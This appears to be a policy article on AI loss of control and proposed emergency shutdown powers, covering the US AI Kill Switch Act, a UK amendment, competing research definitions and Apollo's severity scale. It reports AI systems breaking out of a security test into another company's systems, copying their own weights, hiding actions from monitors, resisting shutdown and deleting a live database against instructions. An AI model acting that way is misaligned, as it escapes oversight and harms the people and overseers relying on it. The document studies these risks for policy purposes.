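# Loss of control of AI systems as grounds for emergency government powers

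## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain made proposals on whether the state may order developers to switch off an AI system that acts against their intentions, and on who would make that finding. The proposals address *loss of control*, in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Computer scientists have discussed this possibility since the early days of their field, according to a January 2026 briefing by the House of Lords Library, the research service of the British Parliament's upper house. In his annual threat update in October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", though he said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios.

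The American proposal is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported for Reuters that it would let homeland security officials order AI companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. One trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen paraphrases as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is wider because it covers an unintended goal, whether or not it is risky. Companies would also have to keep the technical means of obeying an order, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a fine of up to $20 million a day for defying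 one. The sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that its AI had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. In September, senators blocked a related bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to install a shutdown capability, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

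In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, with Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs among his co-sponsors. It would allow a minister to be given "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems they run. The British government has since rejected the idea of an AI kill switch, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing a BBC report.

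### What there is to switch off

There are different types and levels of AI "kill switch", rather than a single button, depending on what has gone wrong, as the German broadcaster DW explained after the Hugging Face breach. This is because of how AI systems are built.

A *model* is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The result is a set of very large but otherwise ordinary files, which anyone who can read them can copy. *Inference* means running the trained model on an input to produce an output, such as the next word of a reply or the next line of a program. H.R. 9917 uses both terms without defining them.

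A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and training one usually costs a great deal. The bill sets its threshold by cost, covering only AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would therefore cover models from a handful of large companies, but not the many smaller ones that hobbyists and universities train.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using accounts, over many steps with little human input. In most agents, a program runs a model in a loop. The program gives the model a goal, the model proposes an action, and the program carries it out and reports the result so that the model can propose the next one. Each step needs another round of inference. Most steps also need permission, such as a password or an access key, because the agent is working on systems that restrict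 access.

An operator can therefore stop an agent by cutting off its model or its permissions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product of the second kind, sold by Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to get round it, but this is the vendor's own claim, and it can only cover credentials the product has a record of.

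The operator in that example may be a different party from the *developer*, who trains the model. An *operator* runs the model or builds it into a service. One model may have thousands of operators, from banks to two-person start-ups, and most of them have never had access to its weights.

The leading American AI companies generally keep the weights of their best models to themselves. Customers send requests over the internet to servers under the company's control, which run the model and send back the answers. Whoever controls those servers can cut off every user at once. This happened in June 2026, after the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the developer Anthropic. The department had restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic, as Roll Call reported, "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended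 the models for everybody. It restored them after the department lifted the controls.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough specialised chips can run the model without the developer's permission, and nothing the developer does to its own servers will interrupt them. Copies get out when a developer publishes the weights, as several Chinese and some American companies do, or when someone steals them. People who study loss of control worry about a system that obtains its own weights and starts running itself elsewhere. An order to the developer would not stop such a copy. Officials would have to find the machines running it, which might be abroad.

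The British government's objection is similar. According to the account on Slashdot, it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available, or was developed, elsewhere. This argument has force for a country whose residents mostly use models run by foreign companies, but less for the United States, where most of the companies that H.R. 9917 would cover are headquartered.

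Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the whole discussion is premature. He told NBC News, in remarks that Giella quotes, that AI systems do not yet take over computers on their own and resist being turned off, and that policymakers would do better to make monitoring mandatory. If he is right, every system that misbehaves is still running on servers somebody controls, and a shutdown order would work. The question would then be whether the state should be able to order a shutdown when the company would rather keep the service running.

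The bill's technical duties fit that picture of servers under somebody's control. A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down altogether. After an order, it would have to preserve the weights, so the model would stop running but remain intact as evidence, and the company could later switch it on again.

### What makes a power an emergency power

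Most regulation works in the open and takes months at best. An agency publishes a rule, companies comment on it, and the rule takes effect on a date everyone knows. Under a licensing scheme, a company applies for permission before it acts. If the agency later believes someone has broken the rules, it has to say so, hear the other side and prove its case before it can impose a penalty.

Under an emergency power, an official makes a finding and the order takes effect at once, with courts or legislators reviewing it afterwards instead of beforehand. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration spends years certifying a new airliner, which is ordinary regulation. But in March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order three days after the second of two fatal crashes. It did so long before investigators had finished their work, and without first having to prove in court that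 the aircraft was defective.

H.R. 9917 contains both ordinary regulation and emergency powers. The duty to keep a working off switch is ordinary regulation, which the department would spell out by rule. So are the fines, which the department may impose only after "reasonable notice and opportunity for a hearing". A shutdown order requires no prior hearing, even though it may force a company to switch off its main product. It requires only that the Secretary of Homeland Security "determines that a covered incident has occurred", meaning any of four kinds of event listed in the bill. The company may ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force while it waits, and judicial review comes later still.

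The government can delay a fine, and a court can order it repaid. Emergency powers rest on the assumption that harm will occur if the government waits. That assumption is reasonable for software, since an agent can take thousands of actions in the time a lawyer needs to draft a petition. Sobel's amendment follows the same pattern with different checks. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI-related emergency was under way, and would have to explain the direction to Parliament within a week of giving it.

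The drawback is that nearly everything depends on the first finding. In an ordinary case, a weak allegation fails at the hearing and little is lost except time. Under an emergency power, officials can shut down the system on a weak finding, disrupting any hospitals, banks or power companies that had built on it, and a court that overturns the order two months later cannot undo that disruption. How good the finding is likely to be depends on who makes it and what they know.

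### The agencies

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) through the Homeland Security Act of 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. H.R. 9917 would amend that act, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives. Most DHS staff work on borders, immigration, airport screening and disaster relief. Its Secretary in late 2026 is Markwayne Mullin.

Within DHS, the work on AI would fall to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps the owners of power grids, pipelines and water systems defend theirs. CISA now deals with private companies mainly through advice, warnings and voluntary cooperation. Under the bill, it would write the rules on which companies and systems the law covers and revise them every year. The Secretary would issue orders through CISA's Director,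 and these could include turning off a company's products.

Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods and technologies need a licence to leave the country, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, including standards for AI. A second bipartisan House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST set standards for identifying agents and monitoring them in real time. The June order against Anthropic came from the department's export-control side, so the United States has already had something close to an emergency shutdown, under a law that Congress wrote for a different purpose. Lieu and Moran complained, in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), that Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut the models down. Small Wars Journal's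 *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's broader argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, or by what standard.

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies and brings their findings together for the president. The office does not regulate anyone, but it can offer a view on what caused an incident. When a run of outages hit email, air travel and banking in the autumn of 2026, the DNI, Jay Clayton, announced that officials had investigated and found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by a foreign state. A suspected loss of control would raise the same sort of question, with the AI system itself as another possible cause. Giella describes the bill as authorising the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary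 of Commerce and the DNI to step in, but under the bill's text the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the other two and decides alone.

At the start of 2026, according to the House of Lords Library, Britain had a government institute with expertise in testing for loss of control but no AI-specific legislation. The government intended to put the institute on a statutory footing but had not yet done so. The institute was launched as the AI Safety Institute at an international summit in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 to reflect a focus on risks with security implications. Its staff test AI systems for dangerous behaviour and work on two kinds of remedy, which the Library sets out: *control*, meaning procedures that keep an AI system from undermining the people who oversee it, and *alignment*, meaning methods for giving a system the goals its makers intend.

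The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It advises British organisations on defending their networks and helps them when a serious attack succeeds. Like the institute, it has technical knowledge but no general power to order a company to turn anything off. Sobel's amendment would give that power to the Secretary of State, a politician who answers to Parliament and would presumably take advice from both bodies.

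### Four open questions

Legislators have moved ahead before settling basic questions about these powers. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Software does things its makers never intended every day, so it is also unclear which of them would count as a loss of control. Most of the evidence sits on the company's own servers, which makes it hard for anyone else to know soon enough that control has been lost. Even then, an order may achieve little if the system, or a copy of it, is running somewhere the order does not reach. It also remains to be decided whether a security agency, a civil regulator, a minister or a judge should hold the power.

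## What researchers mean by loss of control

Researchers broadly agree on the idea of loss of control but not on where it begins. Some definitions would cover a present-day coding agent that ignores its instructions, while others cover only a future system that nobody could bring back under control without unacceptable losses. Researchers can leave this disagreement unresolved, but legislators have to choose a definition if a law is to let an official switch off a product because its developer has lost control of it.

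### Four definitions

The British government commissioned a study from RAND, an American research organisation. In that study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) defined loss of control as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A *general-purpose* system, such as a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess program. Under this definition, the failure of oversight must have unintended consequences, but it still counts as loss of control if people regain control the same day.

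The European Union has a code of practice for companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists loss of control as one of four "systemic risks", along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The chapter describes this risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" makes the description very broad, because it covers models that people can usually, but not always, shut down. The EU's AI Act narrows it by requiring that a systemic risk be specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones and have a significant impact on the EU market.

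The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of a scientific survey that governments commissioned after the AI Safety Summit of 2023, sets a higher bar. It covers scenarios where one or several "general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control" and where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required instead that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement on what safety researchers should work on, still uses that phrase. If people know how to stop a system but doing so would be "extremely costly", the system could meet the 2026 report's definition but not the earlier one.

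Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, uses a scale instead of a single definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts events into *Deviation*, *Bounded Loss of Control* and *Strict Loss of Control*, and treats only the last two as loss of control proper.

| Definition | Must there be harm? | Must it be permanent? | Must the system be highly capable? |
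|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues for RAND | Yes, though catastrophe need only be possible | No | No, but it must be autonomous and general-purpose |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Not in the definition itself, but a systemic risk needs a significant market impact | No, though irreversibility counts towards a risk being systemic | Yes, on a par with the most advanced models |
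| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Nearly: regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible | Not in the wording, but the surrounding text assumes it |
| Stix and colleagues for Apollo | Yes, losses of roughly $1.4 billion or more | Only for Strict Loss of Control | No, the scale goes by outcome |

How much harm a loss of control causes is a separate question from whether it is permanent. An early version of the international survey, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), said that an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". For example, a program might copy itself onto forgotten servers and resist every attempt to remove it, but do no harm beyond using electricity. A brief loss of control could also be very harmful, for example if an agent did enormous damage in a minute and then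 obeyed the next instruction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for its loss-of-control scenarios: the system is able to undermine human control, it tends to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Assessments of the first condition, capability, go out of date fastest. The report assessed existing systems as not capable enough in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face.

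### How Apollo arrived at three degrees

Stix and colleagues first looked for a shared definition and did not find one. Writers disagreed about whether the system had to be more intelligent than people, whether people lost control or only oversight, and whether they could regain it. Definitions from other industries did not help either. In car safety, loss of control can mean a car veering off the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source.

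So they turned from definitions to scenarios, reviewing 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario if it narrated in detail, or argued step by step, how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They then kept those that fitted any of four existing definitions of loss of control, including the EU code's and one from a US Senate bill, which left 40. Finally, they classed a scenario as concrete if they could put a monetary cost on its outcome, either from a published estimate for a similar disaster or from a rough calculation of their own.

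Only 12 scenarios passed. Four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four were a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

The researchers plotted these on a graph by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing the AI system from doing more and by halting whatever it has already set off. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall, rather than standing the fallen ones up again.

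They used economic loss to measure both dimensions, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log(loss in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 scores 0, a loss of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. Losses in the 12 scenarios ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so they score between about 71 and 100.

Stix and colleagues based the line between Deviation and Bounded Loss of Control on a 2011 assessment of which events were serious enough to count as national-level. The Department of Homeland Security, which would issue orders under H.R. 9917, led the assessment. For a cyberattack on data, the assessment set the threshold at $1 billion in losses, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation to about $1.4 billion, a score of 62. They drew the line between Bounded and Strict at existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term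 potential. They found no agreed figure for that, so this second line is only illustrative.

A *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Two examples are a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. *Bounded Loss of Control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually pull the affected systems offline while the AI resists. *Strict Loss of Control* is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and the other four were Strict.

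Stix and colleagues infer from that last result that the term does not cover the AI mishaps that happen today. This is the weakest step in the study, because people who write scenarios about AI disasters would seldom include minor mishaps, whether or not the term covers them. The sample is also small, since 28 of the 40 scenarios were dropped for lack of a monetary estimate of their harm. Extinction is easier to price than most outcomes, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have skewed the mix of scenarios that remained.

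The graph also uses the same dollar estimate for both of its axes, severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely specified how long the harm would last. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph can't distinguish a huge loss that ends at once from a small one that nobody can stop. The lower boundary is also debatable. The 2011 assessment had a threshold of only $100 million for a cyberattack on physical infrastructure, so an agent that did $500 million of damage to a power grid could meet the department's test for a national-level event and still be a Deviation on Apollo's scale.

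Terms for different degrees of loss of control are useful even if the measurements are rough. In its summary for policymakers, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that laws state which degree they mean, because legislators who don't distinguish between them risk overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious ones.

### Malfunction, misuse, theft and dependence

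A *malfunction* is a failure to work as intended, and most malfunctions leave people in control of the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user. Nobody had intended this, so the chatbot was *misaligned*, but this was not a loss of control because the people responsible for the chatbot could still change it or take it offline.

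Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunctions might occasionally trigger a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a case in which many agents compete for energy or money faster than people can follow, until they have drained the supply. He classes this as *accidental* loss of control, as opposed to *adversarial* loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to contain it. He proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases, like the halts that stop trading on a stock exchange. For adversarial cases, he proposes steps that officials authorise one at a time, from closer monitoring up to cutting power.

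*Misuse* differs from loss of control because somebody is in control of the system. If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the model is doing what its user wants, so it is not "outside of anyone's control", as the 2026 report's definition requires. A case is harder to classify when a person deliberately releases a system that nobody can recall, which the report suggests someone might do out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI. Such an act begins as misuse and becomes loss of control once the person who released the system can no longer stop it.

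The EU code uses one term, "(self-)exfiltration", both for the theft of a model's weights and for a model copying itself out of a company's systems. A thief can still stop a stolen copy, but perhaps nobody can stop a model that has copied itself out. The single term suits a company's security staff, who guard the same files either way, but it is less helpful to a government deciding how to respond. Police can arrest a thief, and diplomats can bargain with a foreign intelligence service, but these options may not exist if the model copied itself.

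*Dependence* is the hardest to separate from loss of control, because many researchers regard it as one kind, which they call *passive*. In *active* loss of control, the system itself undermines human oversight. According to the House of Lords Library, passive loss of control could come about as decisions become too fast or complex for people to check, people trust automated answers too much, and competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. Studies have found some early signs of this in individuals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These effects are modest and fall far short of a society being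 unable to switch off its machines.

The Singapore Consensus includes passive loss of control in its definition. So does Gruetzemacher, who counts even cases where the only obstacle is that people cannot agree to turn the systems off. The 2026 report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, and Stix and colleagues left out gradual disempowerment because its outcomes were too uncertain for their method. Leaving passive loss of control out seems right for an emergency power. Dependence builds up over years, so there is no moment when an emergency begins, and a sudden shutdown would cause the disruption people feared.

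### An ignored command and a costly switch

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to stop deleting old files, but it continues for forty seconds and stops when she repeats the command. The EU code's definition, read literally, covers this case because she could not reliably shut the agent down. But the event has no significant impact on the EU market, and Stix and colleagues argue that the code's drafters cannot have meant to include such cases. The 2026 report's definition excludes it because she only had to type one more line to regain control. Whether RAND's definition covers it depends on what was in the files.

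If the same agent controlled the valves on a gas pipeline, forty seconds would be long enough to cause an explosion. RAND's definition would clearly apply. The 2026 report's definition still would not, because the engineer regained control almost at once. Apollo's scale would rank the event by the size of the loss. Because it uses one figure for both dimensions, it would also rate a forty-second failure as highly persistent.

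The reason the agent ignored the command also matters for predicting its future behavior. If the message arrived late, the agent is probably safe to restart, but if the agent received it and carried on anyway, later obedience is not very reassuring. Stix and colleagues do not count Deviations as loss of control, but they allow that some could be early warnings of something worse.

In another hypothetical case, forty hospitals handle admissions, staffing and drug orders through one AI system. It starts moving patients according to priorities nobody chose, and it overrides the staff when they correct it. The off switch works, but the hospitals have no paper system to fall back on, so shutting the system off would close them for a week.

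The 2025 wording of the international report arguably excludes this case because there is a clear path to regaining control, but the 2026 wording includes it because that path is extremely costly. The case also fits the EU code's definition, which joins "direct, modify, or shut down" with an "or", so it covers staff who can shut the system down but can't direct it. On Apollo's scale, the case would be Bounded Loss of Control if the losses passed $1.4 billion.

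The harm from shutting down the AI has little to do with the AI. If the hospitals had kept paper records and practised using them, the same AI behaviour would be just an expensive malfunction. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown would make officials more willing to order one. A legal test based on how much harm regaining control would cause therefore depends partly on how well the victims prepared, which the developer may not know and cannot change.

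If the system were following its instructions but the hospitals could not manage without it, they would be dependent on it. The 2026 wording would not cover this, however hard the system was to replace, because the hospitals would still be directing it.

### Handing over decisions by choice

Finally, suppose a country votes in a referendum to let an AI system set its health budget. Nobody has made a mistake, and the system has not resisted anyone. People could disagree about whether the voters have lost control or exercised it. AI executives argued publicly about a similar question in November 2026.

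Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Proponents argue that once an AI system demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They point to self-driving cars, saying that if these are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

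Mills also quoted public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the systems think makes sense to reward, perhaps drawing on human values. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

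Critics told Axios that this was a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI called the belief that a handover is coming "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though he added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good.

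Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports him saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that the reporting had blurred the difference between an AI system that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared the issue to autocracy, which would be unacceptable even if it made decisions more efficiently. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes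 that he had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic.

The distinction between governing and completing a task explains much of what Mills quoted. Handing over a safety-critical decision can mean letting a car brake for itself, which few people would call governing. The distinction fits Amodei's essay less well, because the essay raises the possibility, without recommending it, that AI systems could decide who gets what, and such decisions are a large part of what governments do. The distinction also weakens as tasks accumulate. A system that ranks patients for kidney transplants is completing a task, but it is also applying a public policy about who should live, and a country could delegate a thousand such tasks without ever voting on whether to delegate so much. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has a similar fear that people will stop understanding the financial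 and political systems around them.

For a definition, it matters more whether people can reverse the decision. If parliament can undo the referendum next year, and civil servants still know how to draw up a budget, none of the definitions applies. If the skills have gone, or too much else depends on the system to remove it, the Singapore Consensus would count the result as loss of control, even though everybody consented and the hospitals may be running well. An emergency order would be a strange remedy, because it would let one official overrule the voters' decision on the ground that they should not have made it.

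### What a legal definition has to settle

These cases leave four features for a legislator to fix: degree, duration, severity and reversibility.

No agent obeys every instruction, so anyone defining loss of control must choose how much control people must have lost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warnings from 0 to 5, with 5 for cases where corrective measures no longer work and harm is occurring at scale. A law could adopt a similar scale, or it could treat any refusal of certain commands, such as the command to stop, as serious. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

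Duration is difficult to define for a different reason, which is that an official who has to act in the first hour does not know whether the failure will last a minute or a month. It may also be unclear when the failure began, and Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control may be a "creeping problem" in which nobody can say when control was lost. A definition can require that the failure has lasted for some time, which gives a fast system longer to do damage, or it can rely on a forecast of how long the failure will last, which may be wrong.

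For severity, drafters face the same choice between harm that has happened and harm that someone expects. They must also decide how to measure the harm. A dollar threshold is easy to state, but the pipeline and power-grid examples suggest that the choice of threshold matters a good deal, as does whether drafters count deaths separately.

Most of the definitions do not distinguish between two kinds of reversibility, regaining control of the system and undoing what it did. The company whose agent wiped its database could have regained control of the agent within seconds and still have lost the data permanently. A shutdown order helps only with regaining control, so it is of little use at the top of the scale, where Gruetzemacher sees no role for a response plan and recommends spending on prevention instead. A statute that required permanent loss of control would authorise an order only when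 the order could no longer work. If the statute required neither harm nor persistence, it would authorise orders against almost any agent now on sale.

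## How laws turn loss of control into a trigger

H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security treat an event as a loss of control even if it harmed nobody and ended within a minute. The trigger in NC12, Sobel's amendment in Britain, depends on how much danger there is to infrastructure, national security or life. The trigger in California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, depends mostly on injuries that have already happened. H.R. 9917 and NC12 lead to orders, while SB 53 only requires a developer to report the event.

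### The four kinds of covered incident

Lieu's office posted a draft of H.R. 9917 dated 13 July 2026, with the definitions at the end. The version introduced ten days later has the same long title, according to the official U.S. House record. Broadband Breakfast's description of that version matches the draft on the cost and revenue thresholds, the limit to systems offered to third parties and the exclusion for testing.

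Under the draft for the U.S. House of Representatives, a covered incident is any of these events, if it happens outside testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a "lawful instruction" to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that is "unintended by a developer or operator" and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
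- a loss-of-control scenario

Only unintended conduct has to cause deaths or damage to count as a covered incident, so an agent that hides one harmless action from a monitor has caused one. The sabotage clause does not require the saboteur to be the AI system, so an employee who disabled the shutdown tool to keep a service online would also trigger it.

The bill's supporters describe a narrower power. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced the bill as a way to slow or stop a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". In the same announcement, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario does not require such a risk. However, an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a harmless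 incident should lead to a mild order, such as suspending one account, though the Secretary judges what is proportionate.

There is a good argument for leaving harm out of the trigger. The Secretary has to find that an incident "has occurred", which for unintended conduct means waiting until ten people are dead or losses reach $100 million, even if they are foreseeable. Interference with a shutdown instruction is a warning officials can act on before anyone is hurt.

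The bill defines a *loss-of-control scenario* as one in which a covered system pursues a goal not "intended by the developer or operator". It gives four examples: the system acts against instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

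The word "including" comes before these examples, and American courts usually take it to mean that a list is incomplete, so an event could qualify without resembling any of them. A company's lawyers would reply that all four examples are serious and that a court should read the general words to cover only similarly serious events, which is also a standard way to read a statute. It is less clear whether matching an example is enough. An agent that changes a safety setting because it cannot otherwise finish its task matches one of the examples, but it is arguably still pursuing the goal its operator gave it.

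Much of H.R. 9917's wording resembles that of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Their bill lists seven kinds of behavior, any of which is enough for a loss-of-control scenario, including deviating from a rule set by designers or operators and operating beyond the scope they intended. Most complex software probably does one or the other at some point. But Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Department of Energy to test advanced systems and collect data on how likely such events were, and overcounting does little harm in research. H.R. 9917 has close counterparts to four of the seven and counts disobedience only in high-stakes contexts, but it uses its definition as grounds for switching off products.

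### What "intended" means

The bill does not define "developer" or "operator", and it has no rule for cases where they want different things. Suppose a shop builds a model into its customer-service agent and tells the agent not to mention refunds, but the developer has trained the model to answer direct questions honestly. When a customer asks about refunds, the agent pursues a goal the shop did not intend if it explains the policy, and one the developer did not intend if it dodges the question. If the bill is read to require that both companies intended the goal, either response is a loss of control. A court would probably avoid this by reading the bill to cover only goals that *neither* company intended, which is also the more natural reading of its wording.

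That reading leaves a gap, because anyone who runs a model is arguably its operator, including a criminal who builds it into his own software or a thief with copied weights. Any goal that such a person intended would fall outside the definition. The clause on deaths and damage uses "a developer or operator" instead of "the developer or operator", so a court could read it as covering harm that the operator wanted and the developer did not. The same attack might then be a covered incident if it caused $100 million of damage but not if it caused $99 million.

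The intentions of users, as distinct from operators, do not count, although users set most of a chatbot's immediate goals. Developers presumably intend their models to help with whatever users lawfully want, but if such a general intention is enough, many odd goals count as intended.

Drafters could adapt a rule from a liability bill in the U.S. Senate. The bill treats a deployer's deliberate change to a product as a "substantial modification" if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it and if it alters, for example, the product's purpose or function. Under a similar rule, the developer's intention would count until an operator made such a change, and the operator's would count afterwards. This would cover someone who turned a coding assistant into a burglar's tool. It would help less with everyday instructions like the shop's, because developers expect them.

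An official would also have to work out what the system's goal was. A model's weights contain no written statement of its goal, which means much of the evidence is what the system did, and the same action can fit many goals. An agent that deletes a server's log files may be freeing disk space, hiding its tracks or following an instruction it misread. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour, in a field called *inverse reinforcement learning*, cannot rule out even a system that values every outcome equally from behaviour alone, because no other action would have served it better. Further observations narrow the possibilities. If the agent still deletes logs when the disk is nearly empty, saving space is a poor explanation. But the Secretary may have to decide before anyone has run that test.

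Goals also come at different levels. Suppose an operator tells an agent to cut the company's cloud-computing costs, and the agent deletes the backups. On a strict reading, there was no unintended goal, only a bad way of reaching an intended one. On a looser reading, deleting the backups was itself an unintended goal that served the intended one. Agents often fail by taking an unwanted step towards an intended goal. The bill would cover few of these failures or nearly all of them, depending on how the Secretary described what the agent was doing.

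An ordinary bug, such as a payroll program rounding wages wrongly, should not qualify, because the program isn't pursuing a goal. The line is less clear with agents. An operator who types the wrong account number instructs the agent to pursue a goal he did not intend, and the agent may then do so without error. The bill has an exception for trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days, but the exception applies to breaches of the company's own duties, so a trivial event can still be a covered incident.

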